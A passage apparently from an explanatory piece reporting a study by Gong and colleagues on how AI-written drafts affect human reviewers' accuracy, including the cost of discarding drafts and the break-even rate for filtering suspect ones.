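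The drafts also helped some reviewers avoid mistakes. With evidence available, a draft changed accuracy by an average of −0.6 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The evidence in these tests was always adequate and the answers were short and checkable, so the average effect may differ where evidence is incomplete or tasks are open-ended.

Discarding every draft wouldn't help, because without them accuracy fell by 21 to 25 points on questions where the draft had been right. On the database task, where the drafter often fails, Gong and colleagues estimate that at least 66% of the drafts removed by a filter for suspect drafts must be wrong for the filter to help. On a reading task where only 13% of drafts were wrong, the minimum is 94%.
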